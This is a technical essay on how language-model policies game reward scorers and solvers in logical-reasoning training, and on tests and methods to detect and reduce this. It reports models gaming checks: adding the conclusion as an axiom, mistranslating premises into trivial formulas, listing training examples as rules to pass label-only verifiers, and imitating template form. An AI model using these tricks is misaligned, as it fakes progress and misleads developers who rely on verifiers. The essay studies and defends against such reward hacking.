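Xu and colleagues report averages of 71.4% for LogicReward and 66.0% for the learned reward model. The unweighted averages of the eight figures for each are 68.9% and 67.3%, which reduces LogicReward's lead from 5.4 points to about 1.5. The published averages may give some test sets more weight. The learned reward model also did better on ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and ProverQA, three synthetic logic datasets where we would expect a prover to have the greatest advantage.

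All these scores included whether the final answer was right. That information would not be available for an open argument. Without it, LogicReward beat the confidence score by 1 point and the learned reward model by 2.

The best evidence that LogicReward improved the reasoning itself comes from the researchers' manual check of 100 correct answers from each of several models for flawed steps. The model trained with LogicReward had a rate of faithful reasoning 11 points higher than the original Qwen3-8B.

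### Premises taken from the question

A policy can also make a step pass by listing the claim it is supposed to prove among the premises. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, test for this while a model is writing. Each step gets the score

λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification,

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Fidelity is 1 only if every assertion comes from the given premises and not from the question, any added common sense is acceptable, and the assertions do not contradict one another. The last condition matters because contradictory premises entail every conclusion. If the score is too low, the model discards the step and tries again.

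Z3 checks the logic, but GPT-4o-mini both translates the steps and judges their fidelity. It is instructed to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts with the context, so it could miss an invented premise that conflicts with nothing. The verification score also gives partial credit when Z3 reaches no decision. As described, it gives zero for steps that can't be translated and for conclusions that the premises contradict. A conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises but doesn't contradict them either might also earn partial credit.

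In a test on tax law questions, 32.6% of GPT-4o-mini's steps initially failed verification. Using the solver score alone to decide which steps to rewrite lowered the failure rate to 15.8%, and adding the fidelity check lowered it further to 10.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding the fidelity check raised the failure rate from 7.9% to 9.9%.

Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on reasoning that had passed the checks, along with examples of rejected steps and their corrections. Average accuracy rose for all three, including from 55.1% to 68.1% for Llama. But the share of steps that failed verification also rose for two of them, from 41.7% to 43.2% for Llama and from 37.9% to 46.3% for Mistral-7B, and it fell only from 47.4% to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. These averages over the eight test sets suggest that the models learned to reach the right answer more often without getting much better at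 writing steps that a solver would accept.

In one printed example, the fine-tuned Qwen model lists "The hypothesis states: Sally is not bitter" among its premises, which the prompt forbids. This did no harm because the model had already derived the claim, but it shows that a model can still do this after training on checked data.

### The translation gap

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, the most direct study of translation, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 English logic problems into Lean and write proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from the translated premises, called axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

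When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, the researchers found no systematic cheating. Both models usually reported that they could not prove a claim instead of forcing a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Of 124 wrong answers with working proofs, 77% had faithful translations.

The results were worse when the model had to translate first and then prove the claim without changing the translation. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This usually happened after an earlier proof attempt had failed. A program can catch such additions by comparing the two versions of the translation.

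DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it made mistakes in translation. In one problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate and could not complete the proof, so it added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". A faithful proof needs a rule that medals won at the place where an event is held count as medals won at the event.

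The language model that judged the translations missed DeepSeek-R1's error. A human reader might miss it too, because the inference is reasonable and the answer was right. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) studies the related problem of certifying that a mathematical statement and its formal version mean the same thing.

Both models were prompted, without any training against Lean. Reinforcement learning could make mistranslation more common, because a policy that does its own translation would get more reward whenever an unfaithful axiom made a failed proof succeed. With a separate translator, the policy could instead learn to word flawed steps so that they are translated as valid ones. Setting the formal premises in advance, as PRoSFI does, prevents the first problem.

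Keeping prose and formulas aligned creates its own problems. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes training examples that alternate between prose and code for a solver or another program. When the program's output differed slightly from the result predicted in the prose, a language model rewrote the prose to match. In an early version, every step had to end in a formal verdict, and the models began to state the answers to sums for Z3 to confirm instead of calculating them. Their mathematics improved when checking became optional. The final system still did much better than one trained on prose alone, although its reinforcement-learning reward covered only format, tool use and the final answer, not the solver's verdicts.

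### What a prover can offer everyday argument

In a closed problem with formal premises, a prover fixes the main weakness of a learned scorer, because no change of style can make an invalid formula pass. A developer can also add checks, such as whether the policy used the rule it named. The prose around the formulas remains unchecked, but the policy has a reliable incentive to produce valid formal steps.

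Everyday arguments rarely come in this form. Zhang and colleagues note that their benchmarks leave out ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and the effects of context on meaning, among other things. *Rubric as Reward* makes a similar distinction for logic problems. In its reward, programs check the final answer, the format and the validity of each step, but the use of premises and the completeness of the reasoning are matters of judgment.

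A prover also rejects many good arguments that were never meant to be deductively valid. Suppose evictions fell in five cities after they capped rents, and the policy being trained writes that a cap would probably reduce evictions in a sixth. The five cities are some evidence for this conclusion, but it could be false even if the premises are true. The policy could get the argument accepted by adding the premise "capping rents always reduces evictions". The argument would then be valid, but it would rest on a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. Training on a prover's verdicts alone could therefore teach a policy to overstate its premises instead of saying that a conclusion is only probable.

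## How can imitation of form be detected?

A developer can test the scorer before training, compare its scores with independent checks while the policy trains, and test the policy afterwards. The early tests take fewer resources, but they cover only the kinds of answer that someone thought to include.

### Before training: cross validity with form

The simplest test is to have the scorer rate four versions of each argument: valid and invalid, each in template form and in plain prose. Suppose the average scores match those in the earlier four-answer example.

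| | Template | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Invalid | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The validity effect is the average rise in score when an argument becomes valid but its form stays the same. The form effect is the average rise in score when an argument moves from plain prose to the template but its logic stays the same.

Validity effect = [(0.9 − 0.7) + (0.5 − 0.1)] / 2 = (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3

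Form effect = [(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.1)] / 2 = (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5

This scorer detects validity but responds more strongly to form.

Pairing each valid version with each invalid one gives four comparisons. The scorer gets three of them right, an accuracy of 75%, but it scores the invalid template argument (0.7) above the valid plain one (0.5). That comparison matters most for detecting imitation. Its margin always equals the validity effect minus the form effect, here 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a scorer gets it wrong, on average, whenever form affects its scores more than validity does.

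The gap between the two invalid scores also matters. Almost every answer to a hard problem is invalid, so training mostly compares invalid answers with each other. Under the KL-regularized formula, a gap of 0.6 at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of template form among invalid answers by exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends that a well-formatted wrong answer score about as badly as a poorly formatted one. A validity scorer should likewise give both invalid versions nearly equal, low scores.

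RM-Bench, a benchmark for general reward models, already uses a crossed design. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark puts right and wrong answers into three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and compares every right version with every wrong one. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer does. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. The scorer in the example would get 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones.

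### How to build the test from synthetic proofs

The developer takes a valid proof from a generator, makes one change that breaks it, confirms both labels with a solver, and writes each argument in both forms.

| | Template | Plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Premise 1: Every archivist is a cyclist. Premise 2: Every cyclist is a baker. Premise 3: Mira is an archivist. Therefore, Mira is a baker. | Mira must be a baker, because she is an archivist, every archivist is a cyclist, and every cyclist is a baker. |
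| Invalid | Premise 1: Every archivist is a cyclist. Premise 2: Every baker is a cyclist. Premise 3: Mira is an archivist. Therefore, Mira is a baker. | Mira must be a baker, because she is an archivist, every archivist is a cyclist, and every baker is a cyclist. |

The valid and invalid versions contain the same words, so a scorer can't infer the label from length or vocabulary. The test should also include other errors, such as a missing premise or a misapplied rule, because a scorer might have learned to spot only reversed statements.

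A language model can write the plain versions of longer proofs, but it may drop a step or repair the error. A second model can translate each plain version back into formulas, and a solver can check whether these formulas are equivalent to the originals. People should still read a sample, because both models can make the same mistake.

The labels may leak through the wording in less obvious ways. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks for this in another synthetic benchmark by training two simple classifiers on style alone. One uses the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other uses word and sentence counts, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. If such a classifier can separate valid arguments from invalid ones of the same form, a scorer could also do so without following the logic.

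Function words need more care in logic than in most writing, because "not", "all" and "some" affect validity. If the generator often breaks proofs by changing "all" to "some", the classifier will learn that "some" suggests an invalid argument. The fix is to add valid arguments that use "some" and invalid ones that use "all" until neither word predicts the label.

Real arguments can also vary in how closely they resemble the template. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. It compares each answer's likelihood under one language model with a baseline from several models, then correlates the difference with the reward. This difference accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for some individual models. A developer could adapt the method by training a small language model on the synthetic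 proofs. Among equally valid arguments, the validity score should not rise with the text's likelihood under this model.

A scorer can pass all these tests and still reward style once a policy trains against it. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, ordinary rephrasing barely changed the scores given by two large scorers, but it removed 43% of the gain a policy had made against a smaller scorer.

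### During training: compare the scorer with independent checkers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much of a policy's progress is real by using checkers that play no part in the reward. The weak training checker was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, judged the same medical and science answers by the same criteria.

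Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the policy on a fixed set of 300 questions per subject. They looked only at new credit, meaning criteria that the training checker had marked as unmet at the previous test and now marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of this credit, weighted by the importance of the criteria, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the policy gains credit for 50 equally important criteria and all three members reject 20 of them, the rate is 40%.

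| Subject | Weak checker, first to last test | Strong checker, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the weak checker, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of newly won credit. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern as the main 7-billion-parameter policy. With the strong checker, the rate of unanimous rejection showed no upward trend.

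Requiring a unanimous panel makes these estimates conservative. But an exploitation rate above zero does not prove exploitation. The policy's answers vary between samples, so a weak checker's ordinary errors will always produce some undeserved new credit. The rate could even rise because real improvement is running out, which leaves mostly random changes. A developer could measure this background rate by sampling twice from the same version of the policy and treating the second set of answers as if it came from a later test. In the medical run, the late fall in the HealthBench score is separate evidence that quality declined.

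The researchers also sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, in 35% the checker treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related claim that wasn't specific enough. Judges of logic puzzles make the second mistake when they supply a missing premise. The weak checker made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were similar and hardly changed during training. Studying a checker's ordinary mistakes may therefore give a good idea of what a policy will later exploit, at least with checkers of this kind.

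Independent checkers can miss the same flaws if they apply the same definition of quality. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the criteria, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or irrelevant material.

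A validity reward has a similar gap, since an exact solver gives full marks to an argument padded with irrelevant premises. At least one check during training should therefore measure something the reward ignores, such as whether the conclusion depends on each premise.

A panel of large models is expensive to run at every test, so the researchers also tried a signal that needs only the policy. They put the criteria in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The training checker's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score had peaked. A version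 for logic might put a correct proof in the prompt instead of the criteria, but this is only a suggestion.

The study has one run per setting, and the three panel models may share some errors with the training checkers. For closed logic problems with formal premises, a solver is a better reference than any panel. For open arguments, the choice of reference matters a good deal, because a second scorer trained on the same synthetic proofs would probably also favor their form. Both scorers would then tend to overrate an invalid argument with numbered premises.

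### After training: change the presentation and keep the logic

Developers can test a finished policy by changing something that good reasoning does not depend on. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to inductive logic, where a model has to find a general rule that explains some examples. Each task lists several trains, with the cars in each train and whether it goes east or west. In a very small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

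A model can also answer "train0 goes east". This explains nothing, but it gives the right label for every train in the task, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it. Helff and colleagues therefore check each answer twice, the second time on the same task with the trains and cars renamed, so train0 might become t1. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer naming train0 fails because train0 no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. Both checks need only the model's one written answer, so the test works without access to its weights or private reasoning.

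They gave each model 1,000 tasks, sorted by difficulty. The table shows the number of shortcuts.

| Model | Easier 500 tasks | Harder 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo-3, 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | 0 | 0 |
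| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 chat | 0 | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks, as we would expect if models turn to shortcuts when they can't find a rule. Some were easy to spot, such as a list of ten eastbound trains. Others imitated a general rule. For example, GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, but then named the individual cars, so its answer was still a list of the examples.

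Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Every model that took shortcuts was trained this way, but so were the two OLMo-3 models, which took none. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative, because the later model had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts, while the earlier one took none.

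Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence that the reward causes the behaviour. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary verifier as the reward and one with the renaming check. With the ordinary verifier, the two checks agreed until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. All of this evidence comes from one family of train puzzles, which involve finding a rule rather than showing that a conclusion follows.

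For a validity scorer, the equivalent of a renaming test is to rewrite the policy's arguments in plain prose, keeping every premise and inference, and score them again. Renaming would not expose imitation of the template, because a numbered list is still numbered after the names change. The starting policy's arguments should be rewritten in the same way as a control, which the earlier rephrasing test lacked.

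The opposite test breaks an argument's logic while keeping its presentation. The developer takes valid arguments from the trained policy, removes a necessary premise or reverses a conditional in each, and scores them again. A scorer may lower its score for such changes in ordinary arguments but not in the trained policy's, if the policy has learned a style that the scorer rates highly regardless of content.

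### Why a fixed test cannot confirm a repair

Suppose a developer finds that a scorer favours numbered premises, corrects this, and confirms on a fixed set of arguments that numbering no longer affects the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) proves that this test cannot show whether a policy trained with the corrected scorer will improve, get worse or move toward another bias, because the results on the fixed set can be identical in all three cases. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every argument.

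To apply a version of their proof to validity, let x₁ measure numbered premises, x₂ formal connectives and x₃ true quality. The original scorer gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the corrected scorer gives x₂ + x₃. In the starting policy's answers, each property has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Numbering has correlation ρ₁₂ with connectives and ρ₁₃ with quality, while connectives and quality are uncorrelated.

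In this setting, training with a KL penalty raises the average of each property by its covariance with the score, divided by β. With the original scorer, connectives rise by (1 + ρ₁₂)/β and quality by (1 + ρ₁₃)/β. With the corrected scorer, both rise by 1/β, so the correction changes connectives by −ρ₁₂/β and quality by −ρ₁₃/β. The outcome differs for each of the four starting policies.

| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Effect on connectives | Effect on quality | Outcome |
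|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | +0.5/β | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5/β | +0.5/β | Success, but another bias grows |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5/β | −0.1/β | The bias moves and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same scorers and the same fixed set of arguments, so any score computed from them is the same in every row. The rows differ in how the starting policy writes. If its numbered arguments are usually its better ones, removing the reward for numbering lowers quality. If it tends to use numbering or connectives but not both, removing the reward for numbering makes connectives more common.

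In the original proof, the nonzero value of ρ₁₂ is +0.5, which makes the second bias shrink. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another bias as a redirection. With a value of −0.5, the second bias grows, which is more worrying, and the proof works the same way.

Fixed tests can still be useful despite the theorem, which relies on the test arguments having a different distribution from the policy's own. A developer who knows β can sample answers from the starting policy and weight each one by exp(score/β) to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training makes very rare answers common, which is how the worst exploits arise.

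A second theorem shows that it is enough to train one policy with the original scorer and one with the corrected scorer, then compare their true quality and every other known bias. This result follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, but it is still useful. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of these measurements, and even a complete set would cover only the biases on the developer's list.

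They also tested a correction by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a general reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. The table shows averages over four runs at each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
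| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Under the strong penalty, accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points while the model became slightly more confident. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the untrained model on both measures, so ordinary training was not responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the strong penalty a success.

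Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence, since reward models tend to favour confident answers and a length penalty discourages hedging. They did not directly test whether confidence increased the policy's reward. The rise in confidence is also small, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy with the strong penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a correction can do unnoticed damage than it does for this explanation of the damage.

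In another of their tests, a published correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger for three of the five reward models, with shorter answers scoring higher. Best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the effect of form should also be measured among answers to the same prompt.

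### How well do benchmarks predict training results?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that existing benchmark scores are weakly related to how well reward models work in best-of-n and PPO. Using 14 reward models for mathematics, they looked for a test that would predict overoptimization. To measure overoptimization, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 answers and calculated the area between the curves for the reward model's score and true accuracy, relative to the area under the accuracy curve.

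The table shows how much of the variation in overoptimization among the reward models each kind of test explained (r²), for two different policies.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | How the test counts success | r² for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from an early version of GPT-4 | Right answer scores higher | 0.03 and 0.01 |
| Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Three styles of one GPT-4o answer | Share of nine pairs ranked correctly | 0.41 and 0.32 |
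| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | Share of nine pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 and 0.71 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | Every right answer beats every wrong one | 0.94 and 0.84 |

The human-written answers averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell the right answer from the wrong one by length, without checking the mathematics. Rewriting one answer in three styles, as RM-Bench does, worked better but gave much less variety than collecting answers from different models.

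The crossed test also varies style, so it is good for detecting a preference for the template but probably poor for choosing among scorers. Its plain arguments should come from several models and some human writers. Developers also shouldn't tune a test too closely to one measure, since Kim and colleagues found that the designs that best predicted overoptimization did not best predict results with PPO.

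### A protocol for a validity scorer

The following protocol combines these tests. It applies to closed problems with formal premises, where a solver can check the policy's arguments. The sample sizes are rough suggestions.

Before training, the developer makes the four versions of 200 proofs that the scorer has not seen. The developer then records the validity effect, the form effect, the gap between the two invalid versions, and the share of proofs for which the invalid template argument outscores the valid plain one. With 200 proofs, this share has a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points.

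The developer also sets aside 300 problems for testing the policy. They should range from easy to hard and include some in ordinary prose and some where the stated conclusion does not follow. The starting policy answers every problem twice, once normally and once with instructions to use numbered premises and formal connectives. The second set of answers controls for the possibility that this template itself helps the policy reason.

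Every 25 training steps, the current policy answers the same problems. The log should keep easy and hard problems separate and include:

- the training score and the KL divergence from the starting policy
- the share of arguments that the solver accepts, and the share that cannot be translated into formulas
- the number of words, listed premises, numbered steps and formal connectives per argument
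- the share of premises that the argument does not need, and of steps that repeat an earlier conclusion
- the share of newly high-scoring arguments that the solver rejects, with the same figure for two samples from one version of the policy

After training, the same language model rewrites arguments from the starting policy and the trained policy in plain prose, and the solver confirms that their logic has not changed. The scorer then rates both sets. People should also judge about 100 rewritten arguments from each policy, without knowing which policy wrote them.

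Suppose the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.80 during training, and the starting policy's rewritten arguments score 0.55. If the trained policy's rewritten arguments score 0.58, only 0.03 of the 0.20 gain remains, so most of the gain came from presentation. If they score 0.73, 0.18 of the gain remains, so presentation explains little of it. The solver's results are then needed to tell whether the arguments became more valid.

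| Solver's acceptance rate | Template form | Gain in score after rewriting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Little change | Mostly remains | The policy reasons better |
| Little change | Rises | Mostly disappears | The policy imitates the template |
| Rises | Rises | Partly remains | Both, or the template helps the policy reason |
| Little change or falls | Little change | Mostly remains | The policy exploits some other error |

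When validity and use of the template rise together, the trained policy can be compared with a control, the starting policy told to use the template. If the control does equally well, training has mainly taught the policy a useful layout. If the trained policy does better than the control, and its arguments stay valid when it is told to answer in plain prose, it has probably learned to reason better.

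In the last row, the log may show what the exploit is. A rise in unnecessary premises suggests padding, and a rise in repeated steps suggests that the policy gets credit for easy deductions. If more arguments cannot be translated, the solver's figures may be unreliable, because the policy may be writing text that the solver cannot check.

For open arguments, human judges have to replace the solver, and they should see only the rewritten versions so that numbered premises don't sway them. They need to judge separately whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the premises are believable. Otherwise, a policy that makes its arguments valid by adding far-fetched premises could appear not to have improved, and one that swaps false premises for true ones could appear to have learned logic.

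## What reduces the imitation?

A developer can remove the incentive to imitate by changing the scorer so that it stops rewarding template form. A developer can also change the training run so that the policy gains less from the scorer's mistakes.

### Training data in which form predicts nothing

Suppose a scorer is trained on 500 valid and 500 invalid arguments. Most of the valid ones are a generator's proofs, and most of the invalid ones are prose answers from language models. If 400 of the valid arguments but only 100 of the invalid ones are in template form, a scorer that uses only form will be right 80% of the time. If 250 of the valid arguments and 250 of the invalid ones are in template form, it will be right 50% of the time.

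When a dataset is written entirely in template form, form can't predict the label, but the scorer also isn't trained to ignore form. The RuleTaker classifier, for example, treated most provable facts as unproved once the premises were in ordinary prose.

Three changes to synthetic data address both weaknesses:

- Write each proof in many styles, such as a numbered list, a paragraph and a conversation, with the conclusion sometimes first and sometimes last.
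- Give each valid argument an invalid partner with the same wording and one logical change.
- Add invalid arguments in perfect template form, and have the scorer compare them with valid arguments in plain prose.

The last change matters most when the scorer learns from preference pairs. Training usually minimizes −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose validity adds v to a score and template form adds f. In the earlier four-answer example, v = 0.3 and f = 0.5.

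If both answers in a pair have the same form, the form effect cancels out (d = v), so training on the pair does not reduce it. If a valid plain answer is paired with an invalid template one, d = v − f = −0.2, and training lowers f at a rate proportional to σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. If a valid template answer is paired with an invalid plain one, d = v + f = 0.8, and training raises f at a rate proportional to σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31. With equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, f falls to zero, but it keeps growing if all the pairs are of the second kind.

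There is good evidence that such data changes what a scorer responds to. Training on rewritten examples removed nearly all of the RuleTaker classifier's errors on reworded problems, and the judges that Zhao and colleagues trained on truncated answers almost never accepted empty openings. But both results come from testing only the scorers, and no one seems to have published a run that trains a policy against a validity scorer built from style-crossed data.

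As with the crossed test, a solver should check each argument again after the rewriting. If a language model repairs some of the invalid arguments, the scorer will train on valid prose labelled "invalid" and learn to give it low scores. Even with accurate labels, the developer can vary only the features that someone has thought of, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing every statistical feature is infeasible.

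### A generator that learns to fool the scorer

Another approach is to search for the scorer's mistakes automatically. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up a game between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a generator and a scorer. The generator rewrites a correct step from a mathematics solution to contain an error, and the scorer labels the step as correct or incorrect. They call the resulting scorer an adversarially trained process reward model (APRM).

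The scorer's reward is +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. The generator's reward is +1 if its step is wrong and the scorer accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the scorer rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. Training alternates between the two, with five updates to one while the other stays fixed. Half of the scorer's examples are original correct steps, and the other half come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the scorer can still detect older errors.

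In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it doubled every face after an odd roll. By step 3,000, it had calculated the correct probability of a 2 in each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but took their simple average. This gives 1/4, whereas the correct answer is 2/9 because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

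The game gets its true labels from a set of rules that compare each rewritten step with the original, checking, among other things, whether the two are algebraically equivalent, give the same numbers and use the same units. These labels are less reliable than a solver's, because a correct step that makes a different point from the original could count as an error, and some checks don't apply when a step can't be turned into symbols. Synthetic logic would suit the game better, because a solver could decide exactly whether each altered step still follows.

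The rules also keep the rewritten step close to the original. It must be between half and twice as long, with an edit distance of at most 35% of the maximum, so the generator can't replace a short plain step with an elaborate wrong one. The game trains the scorer to detect subtle errors within a given form, much as matched pairs do, but does little to train it against changes of form. To target imitation, the generator would also need to be free to choose the style.

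### How much did the game help?

In the main tests, the scorer guided four language models as they solved problems, with up to five attempts at each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest of the other trained scorers, and 5.3 points on out-of-distribution problems, which differ from those in training.

The individual results suggest a smaller overall gain, with an unweighted average of about 2.3 points across four models and five tests. The paper lists an average of 72.6% for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, but the five results average 79.9%. Its finding that conventional scorers become less useful with some larger models relies on the lower figure. The paper also attributes the 5.3-point gain to JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam, but the average gain there is 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 on OlympiadBench.

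Still, the results across tests are encouraging, because we would expect them if the game had taught the scorer to recognize errors more generally. APRM did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on MATH500, which resembles its training data, but gained about 3 points on average on the four other tests. On college science questions, it gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points.

The researchers also used APRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, training Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Accuracy averaged over the five tests was 46.4% before training, 49.8% after training on final answers, 52.5% with ReST-MCTS as the reward and 56.9% with APRM. This is a large gain, but the paper gives only final accuracy. It doesn't report the reward during training, the length of the solutions or the validity of the steps, so we can't tell whether the policy had begun to exploit the scorer.

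There is also a proof that the game converges to an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that a penalty keeping each player near its starting point makes the whole game stable, which is not true in general. Suppose the players choose numbers x and y, and each gains axy, minus a penalty of τx²/2 for the first player and τy²/2 for the second. Each player's single best choice is a/τ times the other's number, so if a is larger than τ and both numbers start above zero, the players keep raising them without limit. The support for APRM therefore comes from its experiments.

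The scorer still accepted a proof that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms do not alternate in sign, and another that applied a theorem about concave functions to a function that is not concave. The researchers suspect that the generator struggled to produce such errors. A scorer of logic could similarly accept "if P, then C; therefore C" when nothing has established P.

### Using the scorer to find its own failures

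*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the scorer itself to guide a search for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.

To find a good answer that the scorer undervalues, REFORM starts with a policy that usually writes good answers. At each step, it chooses one of the policy's most likely next tokens that lowers the score, with an extra term intended to keep the text fluent. To find a bad answer that the scorer overvalues, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the score. It keeps a new good answer only if that answer scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer only if that answer scores above the original good one. The researchers then add these failures to the training data with the correct preference and retrain the scorer.

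They did this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence the scorer most. They tested this on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. After retraining, the scorer was on average less affected by extra words, capital letters, repetition and misspellings.

REFORM's search for overvalued bad answers is the half of the method most useful for a validity scorer. It could find invalid arguments in whatever style the scorer overrates, because it doesn't have to stay close to an original text. A solver could also confirm that each argument is invalid, whereas REFORM relies on its second policy to write bad answers. However, simple methods such as random changes found overvalued bad answers about as well as REFORM, which did better only at finding undervalued good ones.

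Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM's retrained scorer with best-of-n, DPO and reinforcement learning (PPO). They report that the trained policies remained as readable, useful and varied as before. These measures show that retraining the scorer did no obvious harm, but they provide little evidence about whether a policy would find new exploits, and none of the tests involved reasoning.

APRM and REFORM look for failures before the policy trains, so the policy may still find others they missed. *Stop Summation* recommends alternating between training the policy and retraining the scorer, so that the scorer keeps up with the policy's outputs, but leaves this to future work.

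### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

If the scorer is still imperfect, the developer can change how its scores become rewards. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, uses the lowest score instead.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the scorer gives positive scores to steps it classifies as correct and negative scores to steps it classifies as wrong.

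| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Announces a plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 2. Makes an invalid inference | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3. Builds on the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

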